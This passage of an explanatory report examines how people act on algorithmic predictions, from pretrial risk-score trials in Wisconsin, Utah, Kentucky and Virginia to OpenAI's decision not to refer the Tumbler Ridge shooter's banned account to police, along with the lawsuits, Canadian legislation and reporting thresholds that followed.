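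It makes sense for a shop to ban someone on weaker evidence than an arrest requires, but to need stronger evidence before sharing the watchlist entry with other shops. Adding a face to a list is rarely urgent, so someone other than the accuser can spend ten minutes reviewing the footage and receipts. That review protects the person at every shop on the network. The check at the door has to be quick, but an employee who is unsure can watch the customer or offer to help instead of turning them away.

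The argument for a lower threshold assumes that a mistake does little harm, so it no longer holds once a shop or casino calls the police. The Peppermill needed hardly any evidence to turn Killinger away. Jager then used the same match to jail him, when his only new evidence was a licence in a different name from that of the man Killinger had been matched to.

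## Risk scores and judges' decisions to detain before trial

Jason Killinger's fingerprints cleared him after 11 hours in custody because the police only needed to know who he was. A judge deciding whether to jail someone until trial has to predict whether that person will come back to court and whether they will commit a crime in the meantime. Many American courts give the judge a score that estimates both risks. No document can confirm the estimate on the day of the decision, and if the person stays in jail until trial, nobody ever finds out whether it was right.

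Judges are also in a stronger position than a guard with two pictures on a phone, because they have the legal authority to decide, a file on the case and long practice at deciding without a score. In the face-matching experiments, many people gave up correct answers when a system disagreed with them. Judges mostly keep to their own view, but it is much harder to tell whether they are right than it was in those experiments.

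### From a criminal record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the best-known of these tools. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, paid researchers to build it from past cases, and dozens of jurisdictions, including three entire states, have adopted it, according to *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The PSA is a points system that can be worked out by hand. Its nine inputs are the person's age and eight facts about the current charge and criminal record. It does not use race or sex, and it requires no interview.

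The PSA produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest. Under the published scoring rules, the score for missed court dates uses four of the inputs. A charge that was already pending, any earlier conviction and a missed court date more than two years ago each add one point. A single missed date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. A table converts the total, which ranges from 0 to 7, into the final score. Someone with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed date has four points, which converts to a score of 4.

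Every jurisdiction uses the same points, but each writes its own table, called a decision-making framework, to turn the scores into a recommendation on bail and supervision. The table works like the threshold in face recognition software, because whoever writes it decides how much risk justifies recommending money bail.

Associated Press (2019) described the case of a defendant named Armstrong in Dane County, Wisconsin. He scored 4 for missed court dates and had no violence flag, and the recommendation was to release him without payment or conditions. He came to court two months later with no new crimes on his record. A little over two months after that, he missed a 10 a.m. sentencing hearing and arrived in the afternoon, blaming a scheduling mix-up. The judge had prepared an arrest warrant but cancelled it. Whether the recommendation was right depends partly on whether arriving a few hours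 late counts as a failure to appear.

The scores predict missed court dates and rearrests better than chance. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA, that found an area under the curve between 0.64 and 0.73. This is the chance that a randomly chosen person who goes on to miss court or be rearrested has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who doesn't. The tools therefore put such a pair in the wrong order roughly a third of the time, compared with half the time for a coin toss.

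### Two trials, in Wisconsin and Utah

Dane County, which includes the state capital, Madison, tested the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 in a randomised trial it designed with Harvard's Access to Justice Lab. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) describes how a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and the numbers in effect randomly determined which hearings would include the PSA. In half of the first hearings after an arrest, the commissioner (the court official in charge) and the lawyers for both sides received a printout with the scores, the facts behind them and the recommendation. In the other half, none of them received the printout.

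The commissioner mainly chose between a signature bond, which let the person go without paying anything, and cash bail, which the person had to deposit before release. Greiner and colleagues watched some of these hearings and found that each one usually took three to seven minutes, and that a commissioner got through 20 to 40 people in an afternoon. The commissioner had usually read the charges and the police affidavit beforehand, could look up court records on a computer, and heard from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. If the prosecutor agreed to a signature bond, the commissioner ordinarily granted one. Much of the printout repeated a criminal record that the prosecutor had already summarised.

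In a second trial, across four Utah counties, judges held no hearing. They read the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer and any criminal history they chose to look up, then entered a decision online. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 first arrests from that trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from Dane County, using interim data from about 40% of the cases in the trial there. The percentages below are calculated from figures in the two papers.

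| | Dane, score hidden | Dane, score shown | Utah, score hidden | Utah, score shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool recommended cash bail (in Utah, anything stricter than simple release) | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge or commissioner required cash bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The tool recommended cash bail for about a third of people in both places, so it was harsher than the Dane commissioners and far more lenient than the Utah judges. Showing the recommendation raised agreement by about six percentage points in each trial. Most of the disagreement remained. Dane commissioners who saw the printout still released almost half of the people for whom it recommended cash bail, and Utah judges still required cash bail from 72% of the people whom the tool would have released. (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put agreement at 70% among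 the Dane cases with the score, but that figure belongs to the cases without it.)

In Dane County, the score hardly changed the share of people who were given cash bail, but it did affect who they were. For example, Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that among people who scored 5 for new arrests, 58% got a signature bond without the printout and 45% with it. Most of the difference was a rise in cash bail of $500 or less, from 19% to 30%. Wisconsin law at the time limited cash bail to the amount needed to bring the person back to court, so a high risk of a new arrest was not supposed to raise it. However, the scores for new arrests and for missing court share several inputs, so many of these people probably scored high on both.

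### Why the outcomes stayed the same

In the final results, 28% of people in the group with the PSA were arrested or cited for a new offence before their case ended, compared with 27% in the group without it. The difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also found no significant differences in missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail or racial disparities.

Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA didn't sort people well in Dane County, where people scored as high risk for missing court missed it only modestly more often than those scored as low risk. The second is that bail itself had little effect on behavior. They estimate that only about 5% of people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail, while the other 95% would behave the same either way.

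If the second explanation is right, even a perfect forecast would hardly have helped, because the commissioners had no effective response to the risk it identified. Imai and colleagues extend this criticism to risk scores in general. A score estimates what someone will do if the court releases them, but not whether cash bail would keep them out of trouble, fail to stop them reoffending, or make their behavior worse, perhaps because they lost a job while looking for the money. Imai and colleagues propose scores that compare the likely results of each available decision, but they haven't yet built one.

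Studies without randomisation have tended to find larger benefits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis of 22 of them that found less incarceration and slightly less reoffending after risk tools were introduced, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. A tool can also get credit for the effects of other reforms, as in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina. Courts there released more people after the county adopted the PSA as part of a package of changes, with no evidence that missed court dates or new charges increased. But according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, the scores could have had only a small effect on judges, because most of the change came at a step before anyone had completed the PSA report.

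### What a detained person would have done

Records show when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but they can't show when a judge jails someone who would have behaved well, because that person never had the chance. Statisticians call this the *selective labels* problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same problem at a lending company. The company knew which approved borrowers had repaid, so it could check an algorithm that was stricter than its loan officers. But it could not check a more generous one, because nobody knew whether the applicants the officers had turned down would have repaid.

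In the Utah cases where the tool recommended release but the judge didn't see the recommendation, 9.8% of the people released had a new arrest or citation within two years, compared with 14.0% of those given cash bail. The judges may have spotted the riskier people, but jail can also make a later arrest more likely, for example by causing someone to lose a home or job. A simple comparison of the two rates can mislead because it can't separate these explanations.

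Randomisation solves part of the problem. Suppose each half of a hypothetical trial has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each half, X, would stay out of trouble if released. Without the score, judges release 600 of those X people, so X − 600 face bail unnecessarily. With the score, they release 620, so X − 620 do. The score therefore reduces the number who face bail unnecessarily by 20, whatever X is. Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to compare the Dane commissioners' decisions with and without the PSA, and found no significant difference in how often the decisions were wrong.

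Commissioners in Dane County never decided by the score alone, so it is harder to work out how well the score would have performed on its own. In the 943 cases where they didn't see the printout, commissioners released 195 people for whom the tool would have required cash bail, and the records show how those people behaved. They also required cash bail from 89 people whom the tool would have released, and how those people would have behaved is unknown. If only half of the 195 avoided a new arrest, following the tool would have led to about 98 unnecessary demands for cash bail, more than the 89 it could have prevented at most. Half is a cautious guess, since about three quarters of everyone in the sample avoided a new arrest.

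The full analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues likewise found that the PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners did, and that the pattern was strongest for non-white arrestees. They gave the same inputs to Llama 3, a large language model, and it was also harsher than the commissioners.

This result supports the commissioners, but the way errors were counted helps them. Only 5% of people in the sample had a new violent arrest, so a court that released everybody would be "wrong" about violence just 5% of the time. When most people behave well, the more lenient decision-maker tends to make fewer mistakes. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore also varied how bad they assumed one error was relative to the other. For missed court dates, the evidence favoured the commissioners if an unnecessary demand for cash was at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date.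 Below that ratio, it was unclear which was better, and the evidence did not clearly favour the score at any ratio they tried.

The same method would have been nearly useless in Utah. In 53% of all cases there, judges who hadn't seen the score demanded cash from people the tool would have released, compared with 9% in Dane County. Imai and colleagues instead obtained the files that the judges had read, including the officers' statements, and assumed that people with similar files would have behaved similarly. The assumption is more believable in Utah than it would be elsewhere, since the judges never saw or heard the defendant. In their results, the worse one considers cash bail to be, the better the decisions made with the score look.

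### Kentucky and Virginia

Statewide studies cover many more judges over several years, though without randomisation. Kentucky made risk assessment a compulsory part of bail decisions in 2011, using a tool that predated the PSA. Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million Kentucky criminal cases. The law changed the kind of bail judges set, but the share of people released rose only a little, and judges gradually returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial both increased.

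Under the Kentucky law, judges were supposed to release people rated low or moderate risk without requiring money unless they had a reason not to. Alex Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges overrode this default more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in whiter counties also responded more to the new default than judges in counties with more Black residents. Both patterns widened the racial gap in bail conditions. Stevenson found no effect on the racial gap in detention after accounting for regional trends. Both findings can be true because Albright studied the bail conditions judges set, while Stevenson studied who stayed in jail.

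Virginia has used a risk score at sentencing since the early 2000s to keep low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies out of prison. Sentencing judges also consider punishment, which is not supposed to affect bail decisions. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) found that people with high scores got longer sentences and people with low scores got shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

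One reason was that the judges were more lenient with young people, whom the tool rated as high risk because they reoffend more. A judge can understand the score and still think a 19-year-old deserves a second chance, so this leniency shouldn't be counted as a prediction error or a misunderstanding. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's account of the study, Black defendants also received longer sentences relative to the tool's advice, even though the advice didn't use race. That disparity is harder to defend than leniency toward the young. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that if judges had always followed the tool, they would have imprisoned fewer people, but reoffending would have risen slightly.

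### Whether overrides improve decisions

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2025) asked whether judges improve on a bail algorithm when they override it. They studied 62 judges in a court that assigned cases more or less at random. Random assignment helps with selective labels because some judges are more lenient than others. If a lenient judge releases nearly everyone with a certain kind of record, their behavior after release shows how most similar people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.

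About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These better judges seem to have used relevant information that the algorithm lacked. They were less likely to release people whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges more often jailed people with an out-of-state address, which did not particularly predict misconduct. Because the study covered only 62 judges, this explanation for the difference is less certain than the overall result.

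In an earlier study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on bail cases and found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. The judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they were lenient with high-risk people arrested for minor offenses. In simulations, the model could have cut crime (mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. No court has tested whether judges who saw the model's advice would achieve similar results.

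These results are hard to reconcile with how well the Dane commissioners did against the PSA, though the tools and courts differed. Ben-Michael and colleagues also compared all of the commissioners' decisions with the tool's. When they looked separately at overrides, showing commissioners the score did not clearly change how often they overrode the tool correctly. They found that commissioners should follow the PSA only when both scores were fairly high and the violence flag was on, and even this rule would have improved decisions very little.

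### People with no case file

Ben Green and Yiling Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, ran a similar test with 554 people recruited online. Participants read short profiles of defendants and estimated the risk that each would be arrested or miss court. Some also saw an algorithm's estimate. Those who saw it predicted risk better than those who didn't, but still worse than the algorithm alone, and they could not reliably judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. The algorithm's advice also raised their estimates more for Black defendants and lowered them more for white defendants.

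Unlike judges, these participants had no authority to protect, no lawyers to listen to and no information beyond the profile, which the algorithm also had. It would have been sensible for them to take more of the advice, but many stuck to their first answers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite another laboratory study in which people changed their prediction after seeing an algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases. People who aren't judges therefore also tend to discount a tool's advice, although judges have better reasons to do so.

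### Ignoring a score and correcting it

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude in their March 2026 review that risk assessment tools have had modest effects at most, and they find no evidence that judges rely on them too heavily. They point to the frequent overrides and to the tool's declining influence in Virginia. While the Dane trial was still running, one of the county's judges told Associated Press that some people think a risk assessment is "like a Magic 8 Ball that works", reflecting the worry that courts would trust the scores too much.

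The evidence supports judges as a group, and the Utah results published in June 2026 point the same way. It is less informative about individual cases. In Dane County, the printout moved about six decisions in every hundred towards the recommendation without making decisions more accurate overall. Some of those changes were presumably for the worse, and a person who had to find $500 because of one was harmed by automation bias, even if the average commissioner did not show it. A trial of the same tool with different judges could also produce a different estimate of its effect. For this reason, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane data to simulate judges who respond more or less strongly to a score.

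Critics of overrides mostly make a different claim, which is compatible with the review. A judge can resist a score completely and still replace it with something worse, such as a hunch about people from out of state. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's study, most overrides were of this kind. A reviewer who never defers to the machine avoids automation bias, but this helps the defendant only if the reviewer also has information that the machine lacks.

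Nicholas McNamara, a Dane County judge who handled later bail reviews, used the printout in a way that makes this more likely. Few of his colleagues consulted it at those reviews. McNamara told Greiner's team that he looked at the two scores and at the record of missed court dates and arrests behind them. He paid little attention to the violence flag, because he didn't know how it was calculated, or to the final recommendation. He treated the printout as a summary of evidence that he could weigh against the rest of the case. It is unknown whether this improved his decisions.

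Judges get little help in learning which of their overrides were right. If they release someone who commits a serious crime, they are likely to hear about it, possibly on the news. But if they jail someone who would have kept a job and come back to court, that person looks the same in the records as someone who would have fled. To detect such mistakes, a court would have to compare the results of stricter and more lenient judges over many similar cases, then tell the judges what it found.

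## When an AI company reports a user to police

Staff at an AI company who find a user writing about a massacre have to predict what that person will do, much as a judge does when setting bail. The judge can read a criminal record and listen to two lawyers, but the staff have little to go on except the user's own words, which could describe a plan or a story. They can close the account but can't search the user's home or question the family, so if they think the danger is real, they have to pass the case to police.

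In June 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, banned a user over such conversations and did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 that user, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

### The account OpenAI banned

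OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and human reviewers examined it to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to police. Ann O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canadian ministers 16 days after the attack. About a dozen employees looked at the conversations, and some wanted to call the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, an account by the victims' law firm, Edelson, that draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The company's leaders chose to ban the account and not contact police. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral.

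The victims and OpenAI disagree about who made that choice. The victims allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR it was "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, had been involved. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations played no part. In the statement Bond quotes, he did not deny that some reviewers had recommended a referral.

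In both versions, the case went to people with more authority, but nothing in the published accounts suggests they knew more about Van Rootselaar than the reviewers did. The Reno officer who phoned his sergeant about a casino's face match had the same problem. The RCMP could have learned more, for example by checking whether she had access to guns or whether officers had already been to the house.

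A ban needs much less evidence than a referral, because the company only has to show that the user broke its rules. For most users it is a mild penalty. But if a user may be planning an attack, a ban without a referral tells them the company has noticed and stops the company from seeing what they do next. Van Rootselaar learned of the ban by email, opened a second account and used it for the next eight months, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped the Tumbler Ridge school shooter focus on guns* (2026). OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it found the second account only after her name became public.

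Leaving the first account open to watch it would hardly have been better, since ChatGPT would have kept talking to her. But OpenAI could have both banned her and called the police.

### "Imminent and credible", before and after

In 2025, OpenAI referred a user to police only if it saw "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", in the words Edelson quotes. OpenAI's policy statement *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) keeps "imminent and credible", but reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user has not stated the target, means and timing of an attack.

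O'Leary had already described this change in February, before the April statement, and wrote that OpenAI had worked on the criteria with mental health, behavioural and police experts "several months ago". The company therefore seems to have loosened its criteria after it banned Van Rootselaar but before she attacked the school. O'Leary also wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it banned in June 2025 to police.

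When a company lowers its evidence threshold for reporting users to police, it already has a list of the people who fell just short of the old one. If OpenAI had reviewed its recent bans for violence when it changed its criteria, it might have referred Van Rootselaar before the shooting. It has since reviewed past cases, according to a statement from Canada's AI minister in Narcity's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*.

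O'Leary doesn't explain in the letter which part of the new criteria the account would now meet. Mother Jones reports that Van Rootselaar later said she was banned over a scenario in which she had named a real shopping mall as the target and herself as the attacker, though she also claimed that the scenario wasn't real. If that is accurate, the company didn't decide against reporting her because a target was missing. The reviewers may have lacked a date, or doubted that she meant it.

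The word "imminent" is a bigger obstacle. The attack came eight months after the ban, and few people would call that imminent. Even a reviewer who somehow knew the date would have had to not report the user if they took the word literally. Imminence is a sensible test for whether police should force entry immediately, but a poor one for whether to tell them at all, because a more distant threat leaves time for a gentler response, such as a visit from a local officer.

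The word may come partly from American law. The Stored Communications Act restricts what communications companies may disclose, but it makes an exception for emergencies that involve a danger of death or serious injury and require disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2026) uses similar language in its policy on government requests for user data. It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots. In December 2026 a federal judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

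OpenAI says it would refer the same account today, but that is easy to say now that everyone knows what happened. A fairer test would mix the Van Rootselaar file with several hundred other old cases, hide the outcomes and ask reviewers which ones they would refer. It would be impressive if they picked her file and only five others, but if they picked 300 others, she would be referred mainly because the new criteria lead to so many referrals.

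### The path from a flag to a referral

OpenAI's April statement describes a longer path than the one a face match usually follows.

| Stage | What happens | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detection | Classifiers, reasoning models and other tools flag accounts and conversations | How many they flag, and at what threshold |
| First review | Trained staff read the flagged material in context, then dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case | The number of reviewers, their time per case and their error rate |
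| Investigation | In a small share of cases, staff assess the overall risk using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones | The criteria, and how many cases get this far |
| Referral | OpenAI notifies police if it finds an imminent and credible risk | What police found and did |
| Appeal | A user can contest a ban, and OpenAI reviews the decision | How many appeals succeed |

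Reviewers are supposed to consider the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, since a single message can look harmless or alarming on its own. This gives them an advantage over a guard who gets two pictures and a few seconds. Users can appeal enforcement decisions such as bans, but OpenAI describes no way to contest a referral to police, and a user may first learn of one when an officer comes to their door.

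OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026), which summarises a company post of 30 October. The company used to refer about 15 to 30 cases a year, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, a summary of another Wall Street Journal report. The new rate is equivalent to more than 800 a year, over 26 times the top of the earlier range. The two figures may cover different kinds of case, and ChatGPT's audience may have grown, but neither is likely to explain most of the rise.

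The post does not break down the 200 referrals by place or outcome. OpenAI plans to publish its first community safety report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and has promised anonymised examples and data. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published counts of the accounts it bans, the appeals it grants and the child abuse material it reports, but none of these counts measures how often it refers potentially violent users to police.

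### An invented example: ten attackers among 100 million users

People who commit mass killings are far rarer than wanted people in a crowd, so false alerts are a bigger problem here than in face recognition. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and ten of them will attempt a mass killing this year and write about it beforehand. The system flags nine of the ten. It also flags 1 in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people.

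Reviewers then read all the flagged conversations. They pass seven of the nine real cases to police and reject 99% of the others, which is much better than the volunteers did with false face matches. Even so, only seven of the about 107 people the company refers, or 6.5%, would have attacked anyone. For half of the referrals to be right, the reviewers would have to reject 99.93% of the false flags.

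Now suppose that after a tragedy the company tells its reviewers to be less strict. They pass eight of the nine real cases, but they also pass 3% of the false ones, or 300 people. The strict standard produced about 14 mistaken referrals for each attacker referred. Loosening it adds 200 mistaken referrals for one more attacker, far more than the old average would suggest.

Whether the extra referrals are acceptable depends on what the police do with them. If an officer spends five hours on each of the 200 extra people, that takes 1,000 hours, or perhaps seven months of one person's work. That would be well worth it if it prevented a school shooting. If officers recognise and stop only one in four of the attackers the company refers, each prevented attack takes 800 extra referrals, which still seems worthwhile if an officer visits to talk. But if armed police raid each house, the raids themselves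 could kill someone.

Staff time may not be the main limit on review. At an hour each, 10,000 flags would occupy about seven reviewers for a year, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford, though the real number of flags could be far higher. Another reviewer of Van Rootselaar's account would have had no more evidence than the first dozen had.

A police visit may be worthwhile even if the user would never have attacked anyone. Mint describes a teenager in Texas who acted out shootings at his own school with ChatGPT for hours and uploaded a photograph of himself with a gun and a map of the building. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and as far as its employees know, he has not hurt anyone. Their decision would count as correct if judged only by whether he became violent, but his parents and his school would probably have wanted to know about the chats.

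Successful referrals are also hard to count, because no one can observe what the user would have done if police hadn't stepped in. Courts can't count the people they jailed unnecessarily for the same reason: no one sees what those people would have done if released. Police could at least tell the company whether they found a weapon and whether they already knew the person, which would help reviewers learn which conversations warrant a referral.

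### British Columbia's lawsuit

British Columbia sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in federal court in San Francisco on 21 September 2026. The province and the local school district allege negligence, a defective product and "aiding and abetting a mass shooting". They want compensation, including the cost of a new school, and a court order requiring changes. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge* quotes the complaint: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." Victims, their families and witnesses had already filed 37 suits.

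OpenAI denies the victims' allegations. In September it asked the court to dismiss their cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses are and whose law and institutions are at issue (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province argued in November that its own case should stay in California because the chat logs and the company's internal review records, the most important evidence, are in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

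Each side has a point about the evidence. The American records can show what the reviewers knew and why their superiors decided not to call the police. But the province also has to show that a call would have made a difference, and the best evidence on that is in Canada, in police files and the memories of officers who would have taken the call.

On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be made public with narrow redactions, according to CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). OpenAI had fought to keep them sealed. Outsiders will be able to judge how alarming the conversations were, but they will already know that the user became the shooter. The government that brought the suit has since lost an election, and its attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the incoming premier to confirm that the province would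 continue the suit, according to CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (2026).

### The argument for a duty to warn

The moral argument for reporting is that someone who knows of a serious danger to others, and can reduce it with a phone call, ought to make the call. OpenAI's staff had read the conversations, and some thought the threat was credible. The company also had the user's name, email address and approximate location, according to the complaint described in Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*.

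American courts don't usually hold people responsible for failing to protect strangers from someone else. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later narrowed therapists' liability to cases where the patient has made a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

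The differences between a chatbot company and a therapist support arguments both for and against reporting users to police. A therapist meets the patient and can ask questions, while OpenAI's reviewers have only a transcript. A therapist with dozens of patients rarely has to act on a credible threat, but a company with hundreds of millions of users would face that duty every day. On the other hand, a therapist who reports a patient may end treatment that was keeping the patient safe. That concern applied less to OpenAI, which had already ended its relationship with Van Rootselaar when it decided not to call the police.

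The *Tarasoff* case also shows the risk of relying on a call to police. The psychologist told the campus police about his patient. They detained the patient briefly and released him because he seemed rational. About two months later he killed Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned.

Canadian police would have had some options short of an arrest. Under section 117.04 of the Criminal Code, a judge can issue a warrant to seize a person's weapons if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the person has them and that this is unsafe. The section does not require an imminent attack. It is uncertain whether police would have found such grounds in the summer of 2025, and David Bruno (2026) rightly cautions in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* against assuming that one report would certainly have prevented the shooting. Still, the local force would have had eight months to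 keep an eye on one person in a town of about 2,400.

### Privacy and the people wrongly reported

At a meeting in the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff used about ten cases to work out when to call police. According to Mint, the company's lawyers argued for restraint because users should have more privacy, a view that Altman had also expressed inside the company. OpenAI has said that an unannounced police visit may distress a young person and their family. Bruno, who supports stricter regulation, also thinks that reporting every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm police.

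British Columbia replies that OpenAI's privacy policy already let it share personal data with the authorities to protect the public. The company therefore had a choice, but that doesn't settle whether calling the police was wise. Privacy seems a weak reason not to report Van Rootselaar, because a dozen strangers had already read her messages, but it is a much stronger reason not to report other people whose conversations look like hers. In the invented example there are at least 100 such people for every seven attackers, and they would include novelists and teenagers who make gruesome jokes.

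Some reported users would be frightened by their own violent thoughts and have told a chatbot because they didn't dare tell anyone they know. If such people expect a visit from police, they may say nothing, and ChatGPT then can't direct them to a doctor or a helpline. It is hard to know how many would react this way.

A referral can also lead police to the wrong person. An email address and an approximate location identify an account, but on a shared computer another family member may have been typing. Details can also get lost along the way, as they did with the cancelled alert at Kenwood High School. A company could reduce that risk by sending police the conversation and the reviewers' reasons for doubt.

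Telling a parent is a milder step than calling the police, so it can reasonably rest on weaker evidence. Bot Mutiny reports that since July 2026 OpenAI has notified parents with linked accounts when it deactivates their teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence. This works only for families who have linked their accounts, and a parent may also be in danger, as in the case of Van Rootselaar, whose victims included her mother.

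The case for reporting more users is therefore strongest when the company asks police to do very little. A company needs less evidence to ask an officer to check on someone than to describe an attack in progress. OpenAI can choose what to send, but it can't control how police in thousands of places respond.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission with powers to investigate companies and enforce the rules, and would require chatbot services to have crisis intervention measures, according to DLA Piper (2026). In late September, when the bill was still before Parliament, CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) reported that companies would have to lower the risk that their chatbots produce harmful content and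 set up protocols for conversations about self-harm, suicide or violence.

In Bruno's account, the crisis duty means interrupting certain conversations and directing the user to human help, which is different from calling the police. But the bill could still lead to more police reports. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* argues that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of a company's gross global revenue, would push companies to monitor conversations more closely and disclose more of them. This is plausible because a company that misses an attacker could face a large fine, while one that reports a harmless user would probably face only a complaint.

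Publishing the results would be one way to counter this. Companies would have to disclose safety plans to the regulator and the public, with evidence of how well their measures work. If the commission required figures on mistaken referrals as well as missed threats, a company could not improve its record by reporting everyone.

Sharma also wants Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to give prosecutors a clearer way to charge AI companies and the people who run them. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, told The Canadian Press that existing offences together with Bill C-34 would give police and prosecutors what they need.

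### Child abuse material, where the law requires a report

American law already requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material when they learn of it on their services. Under section 2258A of the federal criminal code, they must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports on to police. The law does not require providers to search for the material.

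OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports between January and June 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. That is about 700 a day, compared with about two a day for the third-quarter referrals.

The gap has more to do with what the reviewer has to decide than with how dangerous the users are. An abusive image is itself evidence of a crime, so the reviewer only has to judge what it shows, without predicting anything or deciding whether harm is imminent. Software can often recognise a known image by its *hash*, a short code calculated from the file, because identical files produce identical codes.

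New images have no known hash, so companies use classifiers to find them. In November 2026, OpenAI announced one that flagged 48% fewer images in early testing while finding the same number of abusive ones, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT* (2026). If reviewers get 52 flags instead of 100, each flag is almost twice as likely to be right, and they have about twice as long to review it. A better classifier, unlike a higher threshold, can cut false flags without missing more real cases. Reviewers also have to look at fewer very distressing images.

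Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. Extending the reporting rule for child abuse material to threats would be difficult, though. A law that penalizes companies only for failing to report encourages them to report whenever they are in doubt. An investigator can usually dismiss a mistaken report about an image by looking at the file, but a mistaken report about a violent conversation may take hours of police work, and the officer may still not be sure it was a mistake.

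### *United States v. Wilson*

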